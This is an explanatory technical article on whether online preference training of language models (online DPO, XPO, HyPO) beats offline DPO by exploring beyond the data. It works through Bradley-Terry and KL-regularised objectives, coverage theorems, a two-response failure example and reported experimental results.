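# Do online methods beat offline preference training by exploring beyond the data?

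## What it means for online training to go beyond the preference data

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. A developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions, collects judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Offline training uses a fixed dataset of these judgements. In online training, the model writes new responses during training, and a person or another program compares those too.

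Models trained online usually end up better than models trained offline. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches on four public datasets and found that online training reached a higher peak performance on all four. One explanation is exploration: a model that keeps sampling will eventually write good responses that the fixed dataset lacks, and training can then build on them. This explanation is hard to test because new data can mean new responses or new judgements of responses, and a single experiment can easily change both.

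### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the judge preferred and a response $y_l$ that the judge rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to collect these data. A developer first fine-tunes a model on good example answers to get the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The developer then samples two responses to each prompt from the reference policy and asks people which one they prefer. In practice, developers often skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset whose responses came from other models.

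To turn these choices into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these percentages, so preference data can only rank responses against one another. The formula also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls that an unreasonable assumption for datasets that pool many raters, though it relies on the assumption for most of its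 analysis.

### The KL-regularised objective and the DPO loss

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, a network that outputs a score for any response, by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores while staying near the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

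The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Rafailov and colleagues include it because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference policy.

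This objective has an exact solution, with $Z(x)$ as a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response once in 10,000 samples, and this kind scores one point above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces it about 2.7 times in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy produces it 69% of the time. So when $\beta$ is small, the best policy can consist mostly of responses that the reference policy almost never produces. This is the setting where exploration ought to matter. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its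 reward.

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to do away with the separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and only the policy remains. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy on the pairs directly. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be the amount by which it has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response relative to the reference policy. The loss to minimise is

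$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both values of $\Delta_\theta$ are zero and the predicted chance for every pair is 50%. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly.

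The DPO loss has no term for responses outside the pairs. It depends only on the relative probability of $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the probabilities of both can fall together. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. An offline DPO model can therefore also drift beyond its data, but it gets no feedback on the responses it drifts towards.

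### The online loop

Online DPO supplies those judgements. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, gave the method its early form, a loop of three steps:

1. Sample: pick a prompt and draw two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Label: ask an annotator which response is better. Their annotator was a second language model, which they queried with the two responses in both orders, averaging the results, because such models tend to favour one position.
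3. Update: take a gradient step on the DPO loss for the new pair, then return to the first step with the changed model.

Most of their experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the annotator. On TL;DR, a standard summarisation task, human raters preferred the online model's summary in 63.74% of comparisons and the offline model's in 7.69%, and rated the rest as ties. The offline run's win rate fell sharply at around 3,500 training steps, while the online run's kept rising.

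*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different form of the loop that suits proofs. Each labelled pair joins the dataset, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on everything collected so far. Iterative DPO is the same procedure with a large batch of pairs from each policy and fewer updates. Other versions keep an explicit reward model. In the version described in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), people label new pairs in every round and the developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset.

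### Why "outside the support" is a matter of degree

Researchers often describe exploration as reaching responses "outside the support" of the reference policy or the dataset. Strictly, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so almost no response is outside its support in this sense. The practical question is how many samples it would take to get a response of the right kind.

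If that kind of response has probability $p$ on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.0001$:

| Draws | Chance of at least one such response |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the response is practically out of reach with eight draws and nearly certain to appear with 50,000. Actual budgets per prompt tend to be close to those at the top of the table. Guo and colleagues drew two responses at a time, and Swamy and colleagues drew 25 per prompt. A usable meaning of "support" is therefore the set of responses that a dataset or sampler would produce with non-negligible probability, where what counts as negligible depends on the sampling budget.

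In this arithmetic, $p$ should be the probability of a class of responses, such as every wording of a correct proof, because no single long string is likely. Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, to compute the log-probability of its own summaries and of summaries by a PaLM 2 model. The PaLM 2 summaries were clearly less probable, which confirms that one model's typical responses can be rare for another. But all the values, even those for GPT-2 Large's own summaries, lay roughly between −100 and −140, and a log-probability of −100 is a chance of less than one in $10^{43}$.

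The second is that $p$ changes during online training. A model that learns from a partly good response may become more likely to write a fully good one. If $p$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the chance that at least one of eight draws succeeds rises from 0.08% to 7.7%. Ordinary sampling can therefore reach responses that were very rare at the start, provided there are intermediate responses to learn from. Training may also lower $p$.

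Theorists express the same idea with a ratio. Song and colleagues define how well a data distribution $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ using the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. If a good policy gives some response a probability of 0.5 and the data distribution gives it 0.0001, the largest ratio is at least 5,000, and coverage is poor. Global coverage requires a bound on the ratio for every policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference policy. Song and colleagues note that under the local condition the ratio is always finite but can be exponentially large, so a bounded KL alone does not ensure that the data are informative about the final policy.

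Xie and colleagues also use coverability, which is the best coverage that any single sampling distribution could achieve for a whole class of policies. With ten candidate policies, for example, sampling from an equal mixture keeps every ratio at or below 10, however badly the reference policy covers them. Better sampling could therefore reduce the 5,000 above to 10 or less.

### New responses and new labels

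Plain online DPO finds new responses by ordinary sampling from the current model. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because any novelty comes from the randomness of the sampling, and the method does not favour responses for being unusual. They prove that it can fail even when there are only two possible responses.

Deliberate exploration adds a mechanism that steers sampling towards rare or uncertain responses. One such mechanism is an exploration bonus, a term in the training loss that rewards moving probability to rarely sampled responses. The bonus is based on optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward estimate that the data still allow. The model gets a high reward if that estimate is right, and otherwise the label on the new response corrects the estimate.

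Xie and colleagues treat passive exploration and on-policy training as separate problems, though the two are easy to confuse. On-policy training means training on responses from the current model. A run can be fully on-policy and still explore very little if the model keeps writing the same few responses.

New responses can enter training with or without new information about what people prefer, depending on how they are labelled. A live annotator, whether a person or a language model, makes a fresh judgement on each new pair. A fixed reward model, trained once on the original preference data, only extends the old judgements to new text. Tang and colleagues point out that training with a fixed reward model therefore differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the learner can try an action and observe its true reward. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that passing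 the data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any.

| Set-up | New responses | Steering towards rare responses | New preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Online DPO, live annotator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online DPO, live annotator and bonus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

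Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest how much the labels can matter. They trained one online DPO model with a fixed reward model and another with the live PaLM 2-L annotator. With Google's Gemini Pro as judge, the model trained with the fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the other. They also varied the annotator's size. Online DPO won 82% of comparisons against offline DPO, which had learned from human labels, when the annotator was PaLM 2-L, but only 36% when it was PaLM 2-XS, which is no larger than the policy. Both runs sampled fresh responses from the current model in the same way. The 63.74% that human raters gave online DPO therefore reflects a strong annotator as well as new responses, and is weak evidence for the effect of exploration alone.

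### The exploration hypothesis and what it predicts

According to the exploration hypothesis, online training beats offline training because sampling during training finds high-reward responses that the preference data lack. The first of the five hypotheses Tang and colleagues tested is a version of this, in which online responses are more varied than a static dataset because they come from a succession of changing policies. Li and colleagues raise the concern that passive exploration is unlikely to find the best behaviour when it lies in a low-probability region, so the policy stays near a local optimum. Rival explanations for the online gain are higher-quality training responses, feedback on the responses the model is most likely to give, reward models that classify or generalise better than policies do, closer adherence to the reference policy, and an easier optimisation problem. Another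 is that judging responses may be simpler to learn than writing them.

If the exploration hypothesis is right, the online gain should shrink when an experimenter limits exploration, for instance by restricting the online run to responses similar to those in the original data. Any gain that remains must have another cause.

The gain from online training should also be larger when good responses are rare under the reference policy. If one sample in five is good, eight draws contain at least one good response 83% of the time, and a dataset drawn from the reference policy will contain many, so online training has little left to find. With passive exploration, however, this prediction may not hold if good responses are too rare. When the probability $p$ of a good response is 0.000001, even 1,000 draws contain one only 0.1% of the time, and unless $p$ rises during training, the online run will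 find no more good responses than the offline dataset contains.

Finally, deliberate exploration, which adds a bonus, should produce a better model than passive exploration with the same number of labels, or an equally good one with fewer. A negative result here is harder to interpret than one on the first prediction, because a badly designed bonus may fail to steer sampling toward new kinds of responses.

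## A two-response problem in which plain online DPO fails

To prove that passive exploration can fail, Xie and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and two possible responses. The better response, $a$, has a reward of 1, and the worse response, $b$, has a reward of 1/2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who sees both prefers $a$ about 62% of the time. The reference policy nearly always writes $b$. Its probability of writing $a$ is

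$$\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$$

which is 8.2% when $\beta = 0.05$ and about 4 in a million when $\beta = 0.01$.

Apart from the sampling, the problem is easy. Online DPO only has to choose between the reference policy and the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. When $\beta$ is 0.05 or less, the latter policy writes $a$ more than 99.9% of the time. If the judge saw one $a$ and one $b$ in every comparison, the DPO loss would pick the latter policy with about 95% probability after 180 labels, whatever the value of $\beta$.

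Proposition 2.1 in the paper covers the case where the responses come from the current policy instead. It applies when $\beta$ is below $\tfrac{1}{8}\ln 2$, or about 0.087. For any number of rounds $T$ up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$, with constant probability (at least 1/4, by the proof), every policy online DPO produces scores at least 1/8 below the optimum on the KL-regularised objective.

### The proof

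Training starts from the reference policy, which writes two responses. Both are $b$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is at least $1-2\varepsilon$. The judge then compares $b$ with itself, and the DPO loss for this pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(b) - \Delta_\theta(b)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$$

The loss on such a pair doesn't depend on the policy. After $t$ such pairs, both candidates have a total loss of $t \log 2$, so the reference policy is still a valid minimiser. If DPO returns it, the next round begins as the first one did. The chance that this continues for $T$ rounds is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)^T$, which is at least 1/4 when $\varepsilon \le 1/4$ and $T \le 1/(2\varepsilon)$. Substituting the value of $\varepsilon$ into $1/(2\varepsilon)$ gives the limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds.

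The proof breaks the tie between the two candidates in favour of the reference policy. A rule that broke it the other way would solve the problem by luck. But a model trained by ordinary gradient descent from the reference policy would stay there, as in the proof, because the gradient of the loss on a pair of identical responses is zero.

A policy that always writes $a$ gets a reward of 1 and incurs a KL penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$, for a net score of 7/8. The reference policy has no penalty and scores slightly more than 1/2. The actual shortfall is therefore close to 3/8 when $\beta$ is small, so the proposition's figure of 1/8 is conservative.

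| $\beta$ | Reference probability of $a$ | Rounds covered by the proposition | Rounds for a 95% chance of sampling $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 | 776 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | 134,000 | 402,000 |

At the limits in the third column, the exact chance of never having sampled $a$ is 36% to 37%. Sampling $a$ once may also not be enough for online DPO to switch to the optimal policy. The judge picks $a$ in the first comparison between $a$ and $b$ 62% of the time, and DPO then switches. Otherwise the reference policy fits the data better than the optimal policy does, and $a$ has to win two later comparisons before DPO switches.

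The exponential in $1/\beta$ arises because the example uses a different reference policy for each $\beta$, with a rarer $a$ when $\beta$ is smaller. If the reference policy were fixed, the chance of sampling $a$ in the first round would be the same at every $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ does not by itself slow down the search. The example can make $a$ rarer as $\beta$ shrinks because a weaker KL penalty makes rarer responses worth having.

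### Why sampling from the current policy does not help

The same argument covers offline DPO. Suppose a developer draws $T$ pairs from the reference policy, labels them all and trains once. Until the first $a$ appears, online DPO would collect the same pairs, because its policy has not moved. Both methods therefore have the same chance of collecting only $b$. In iterative DPO, the first batch also comes from the reference policy, and if it contains no $a$, so does the second. For all three methods, the chance of collecting only $b$ depends on the total number of labelled pairs.

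Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from a more common complaint about offline DPO. Several experimental papers attribute offline DPO's weaker results to a lack of on-policy sampling, which leaves the model without feedback on the responses it drifts towards. Online DPO avoids that problem in the two-response example because it labels the current policy's own responses in every round. It still fails, because the reference policy gives $a$ too little probability. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would fail for the same reason, since a reward model trained only on $b$ has no information about $a$.

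In this problem, online training ties with offline training, and both do badly. So although the proposition shows a need for exploration, it can't explain the gains from online training that Tang and colleagues or Guo and colleagues measured. It supports a different claim, that ordinary online DPO may miss further gains when the best responses are rare.

Xie and colleagues remark that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. In a variation on their example, the reference policy writes $a$ and $b$ equally often, $\beta = 0.02$, and there is a third candidate policy, which would be optimal if the two rewards were swapped. The first time the judge compares $a$ with $b$, there is a 38% chance that $b$, the worse response, wins. If it does, online DPO selects the third candidate, which writes $a$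 about once in 70 billion samples. Every later pair will almost certainly contain two copies of $b$, so no new label corrects the first one.

Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy would prevent this second failure, because $a$ would keep appearing. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), does this. This change alone would not be enough in the original problem, where the reference policy hardly ever produces $a$. XPO also adds an exploration bonus.

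### How far the result applies to real training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range of $\beta$ in standard implementations. The proposition covers most of this range, but how long it guarantees failure depends on $\beta$. Just below the cutoff of 0.087, the guarantee lasts only two rounds, while at 0.01 it covers more labelled pairs than many projects could afford. Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, above the cutoff, in the experiments accompanying the first version of their paper.

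The cutoff depends partly on the constants in the proof. If the reference probability of $a$ is $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ instead of $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, the optimal policy still produces $a$ most of the time and the reference policy still falls short by more than 1/8. The limit on the number of rounds then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(4\beta)}$, which is 6 at $\beta = 0.1$, 74 at 0.05 and 134,000 at 0.02. So the problem is still present at $\beta = 0.087$ and becomes mild somewhere around 0.1, at least for rewards of this size.

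The size of the rewards matters as much as $\beta$. If both rewards are multiplied by $s$, the same proof gives a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{s/(8\beta)}$ rounds and a shortfall of at least $s/8$. With rewards of 5 and 2.5, a judge prefers $a$ 92% of the time, and the limit at $\beta = 0.1$ is 259 rounds, the same as at $\beta = 0.02$ in the original problem. One therefore can't tell much from a published run's $\beta$ without knowing how strong the preferences are. Where judges nearly always agree that one response is better, the gap in rewards is large, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 that seems safe may behave like a much smaller one.

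There is also a limit on how rare the optimal policy's preferred responses can be under the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If the optimal policy writes some response half the time at $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy must therefore write it with a probability of at least about 1 in 44,000, so a large run could find it by brute force. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 485 million, which makes brute force unrealistic. Wu and colleagues prove that a form of passive sampling is efficient, but their bound on the total shortfall during training contains the same factor, so the two results are compatible.

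The proposition is a worst case with a lopsided reference policy, but online DPO can also fail when the reference policy is uniform. An extension in the appendix to Xie and colleagues' paper allows any reference policy over $K$ responses, where $K$ is between 4 and $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. It gives a reward of 1 to the response that the policy is least likely to write and 0 to all the others. Online DPO can then fail for up to $K/2$ rounds. The rewards make this example a worst case, because even responses that resemble the rewarded one get no credit.

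Kim and colleagues criticize the argument on more basic grounds. It addresses only whether the best response turns up at all, not how quickly the error falls afterwards, so they argue that it can't capture the difference between online and offline DPO in the conditions where DPO works. They do accept that both methods need a minimum number of samples before they can learn anything useful, and in their own analysis the coverage of the reference policy sets that minimum.

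### What large batches and similar responses change

A larger batch makes it more likely that a rare response appears before the next update. With 10,000 pairs from the reference policy at $\beta = 0.02$, the expected number of $a$'s is about 39, and iterative DPO would very probably find the optimal policy in its first update. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same batch has only a 7% chance of containing any. The batch requires as many labels as 10,000 single-pair rounds, so batching reduces the number of updates but not the number of labels needed to find $a$.

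Batches help much more with the second failure, in which one unlucky label makes the policy stop sampling $a$. If the reference policy writes $a$ and $b$ equally often, about 500 of the pairs in a batch of 1,000 compare $a$ with $b$, and the chance that $b$ wins most of these is below one in a million.

The two-response problem has a single prompt, so all six rounds, the limit at $\beta = 0.05$, go to that prompt. Comparing six rounds with the 50,000 pairs in a whole dataset therefore makes the limit look misleadingly small. If a developer has 50,000 prompts and one pair for each, then for any particular prompt there is only a 16% chance of seeing a response that has probability 8.2%. Whether the run succeeds then depends on generalisation, meaning how far a label on one response changes the model's behaviour on other responses and other prompts.

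The two-response problem excludes generalisation by design, since comparing $b$ with itself gives no information about $a$. In the version with $K$ responses, the judge compares different responses, but the common ones all have equal rewards and both candidate policies predict a 50% chance for every such pair, so the labels still give no information about the best response. A real language model can generalise because it uses the same parameters for all its responses. For example, if a good answer needs two features, and the reference policy produces each independently in 0.2% of its responses, both appear together only once in 250,000 responses. If each feature earns some reward by itself, 1,000 pairs will contain each one about four times, and training can make both more common before the model has ever combined them. If only the combination earns a reward, training has nothing to learn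 from until the combination appears by chance, as in the two-response problem.

Kim and colleagues formalize this idea. In their model, each response has a list of numerical features, and the policy learns one weight per feature, so a comparison is informative about every response that shares those features. They measure coverage by how much the features vary across the sampled responses. Coverage measured this way can be far better than the ratio of probabilities for individual responses would suggest. The number of samples needed to start learning may then grow only polynomially with the distance between the reference policy and the optimal policy. But when each response has its own separate feature, so that comparisons are uninformative about other responses, they calculate that the number of samples needed is exponential.

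## When ordinary sampling from the current model is enough

Online and offline DPO both fail in the two-response problem. Other theorems describe conditions under which online training beats offline training without an exploration bonus. The advantage has two sources, neither of which involves steering towards rare responses: sampling from the current model can keep the policy close to the reference policy, and it can make each new label more informative.

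### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues compare offline DPO with what they call online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a fixed reward model trained on the offline pairs scores samples from the current policy. The offline pairs come from the reference policy, and the analysis assumes that both methods learn the rewards of that policy's typical responses equally well.

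Written out, global coverage requires, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires this, with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies $\pi$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses. Then DPO falls short of the optimum by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and online RLHF by at most order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

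Global coverage is a very strong condition. It must hold for every policy, including any policy that always writes the same response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. For a summary of 53 tokens (word pieces) and a vocabulary of 50,000, that number is about $10^{249}$.

Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage with an example of three responses, of which the reference policy generates only $y_1$ and $y_2$. DPO treats $\beta\Delta_\theta(y)$ as the reward of a response, up to a constant. Suppose this value is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The difference between them is still correct, so the error doesn't change the DPO loss. But each response now has only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $y_3$ gets 9.5%.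 Since the reference policy never generates $y_3$, the KL penalty is infinite. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-43}$ instead of zero, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ were equally good, the penalty would still be about 0.9, most of the range of a reward between 0 and 1.

Online RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so shifting probability to $y_3$ increases the penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference policy can raise the reward by at most $2R'$, so the final KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues accept that RLHF would also fail if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, but they point out that developers usually clip or normalise scores.

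The advantage of local over global coverage is less clear for a language model, because it gives $y_3$ a tiny but nonzero probability. Take a policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes one fixed response with a reference probability of $10^{-100}$. Its KL is only about 2.2, yet its largest ratio is $10^{98}$. Bounded scores help more than a small KL limit, because they cap the ratio for the exact RLHF solution at $e^{2R'/\beta}$. But for scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that cap is still about 485 million. The theorem shows that online RLHF's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's, but that guarantee may be too weak to be useful when $\beta$ is small.

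### HyPO: online samples without labels

Song and colleagues' own algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds to DPO only the ingredient that their theorem requires. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the program computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL term. Nobody labels these samples, and there is no reward model.

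On TL;DR summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO, though the standard deviation across three runs was about 2.5 points. Full reinforcement learning against a reward model still had a higher win rate. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the starting model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, HyPO's length-corrected win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model.

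HyPO gets no feedback on the quality of its samples, so its advantage over DPO can't come from discovering better responses. The advantage is evidence for one of the rival explanations, that staying closer to the reference policy improves results.

Offline training can also reach good responses that are not in the data. In another three-response example from Song and colleagues, the features of the responses are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. Suppose the offline data compare only the first two responses, and the second is preferred. DPO then lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. If each weight moves by 2, the probability of the third response rises to 87%, even though it appears in no pair, while that of the preferred response falls to 12%. This is the right outcome if the true reward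 depends on the features in the same way.

### The coverage improvement principle

When the learner can get new labels, online sampling has a second advantage, which Kim and colleagues call the coverage improvement principle. If a batch is large enough, the update moves the policy to a region where its own samples are more informative about the optimal policy, and the next batch then produces a larger improvement. They prove this for linear softmax policies:

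$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds their weights. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, and the optimal policy has weights $\theta^*$ within distance $R$ of zero. The annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under the optimal policy, every combination of features must vary by at least some amount $\lambda$.

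A policy covers the optimal policy with constant $C$ if no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the optimal policy as under the policy itself. Let $C(r)$ be the worst such constant among policies within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and is never more than $e^{2r}$, so it improves as the policy gets closer. With $\beta$ set to about $1/R$, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors for $d$ and $\lambda$, a batch of $n$ labels takes a policy at distance $r$ to a distance of at most

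$$R\,\sqrt{C(r)/n}$$

For an illustration, take $R = 5$, batches of 50,000 pairs and the worst case $C(r) = e^{2r}$:

| Round | Distance before | $C(r)$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 763 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.1 | 0.023 |

The first round makes little progress because the initial policy covers the optimal policy poorly. By the third round coverage is nearly perfect, and after that only ordinary label noise limits accuracy. The batch has to be larger than about $C(R)$ for this progress to start. With batches of 20,000, the bound after the first round would be 5.2, no better than the starting distance, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

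A learner whose labels all come from the initial policy's samples is limited by their poor coverage throughout training. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reaching a distance $\varepsilon$ offline takes at least order $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels. On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. In the illustration, offline training would need at least 41 million labels to get as close as on-policy training does with 200,000. These figures show how the number of labels scales and aren't realistic totals, since the proved bound for on-policy DPO is also multiplied by a constant of about 2,800 and by factors for $d$ and $\lambda$.

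The offline lower bound also applies to Song and colleagues' online RLHF, because its reward model learns only from labels on the reference policy's responses. Its benefit comes from measuring the KL divergence on fresh samples, whereas Kim and colleagues' method benefits from labelling the fresh samples.

Kim and colleagues observe that if the annotator returned exact scores instead of noisy choices, a learner with linear features could recover $\theta^*$ from one modest batch, and repeated rounds would be unnecessary. So in this setting, repeated rounds help by reducing noise in the estimated weights.

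Their experiments fit the theory, although they don't test its central claim about the number of labels. On TL;DR, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the pairs from the first round. The on-policy model kept improving, while the offline model plateaued early and then got worse. But the on-policy run labelled a new set of pairs in every round, so it had about five times as many labels. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 39.8% to 43.2% to 45.4% over successive on-policy rounds. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. A reward model supplied the labels in both experiments.

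### A sampler designed in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, computed before training. They choose this distribution by G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing experiments to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. In the earlier example, where the reference policy produced each of two useful features in 0.2% of responses, such a design would sample both features often.

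The algorithm needs two rounds. The designed half of the first batch ensures that the learner estimates every combination of features reasonably well, so the policy after one round has good coverage. Samples from that policy then give an accurate final estimate. Each round takes about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, however badly the reference policy covers the optimal one, and the result doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

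This is deliberate exploration without a bonus, but it requires a lot of computation because the design must account for the features of every possible response to every prompt. For a language model, enumerating the responses to even one prompt is impossible. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate design problem for each prompt.

### Two samplers for other penalties

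A developer can also replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses penalties that average $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's responses, where $f$ is a convex function. The KL penalty is the case $f(z) = z \log z$. The paper proves guarantees for two ways of collecting pairs.

One optimistic sampler draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and adds a bonus to the estimated reward wherever reward functions that agree on past pairs could still disagree. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. Under the KL penalty, the bound is proportional to $1/\beta$, whereas the bound for passive sampling in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains $e^{1/\beta}$. Computing the bonus requires solving an optimisation problem in every round,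 which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can be computationally demanding.

Their other sampler avoids that step. It favours responses whose probability under the optimal policy would change most if their estimated reward changed slightly. They call this derivative-based exploration, but under the KL penalty it is close to ordinary sampling, because the optimal probability is an exponential function of the reward. The derivative of an exponential is proportional to the exponential itself, so the rule amounts to sampling from the current policy. For at least half of the pairs, the algorithm tilts one response towards high estimated reward and the other towards low. At $\beta = 0.1$, this is equivalent to sampling from the policies that would be optimal at $\beta = 0.091$ and $\beta = 0.111$.

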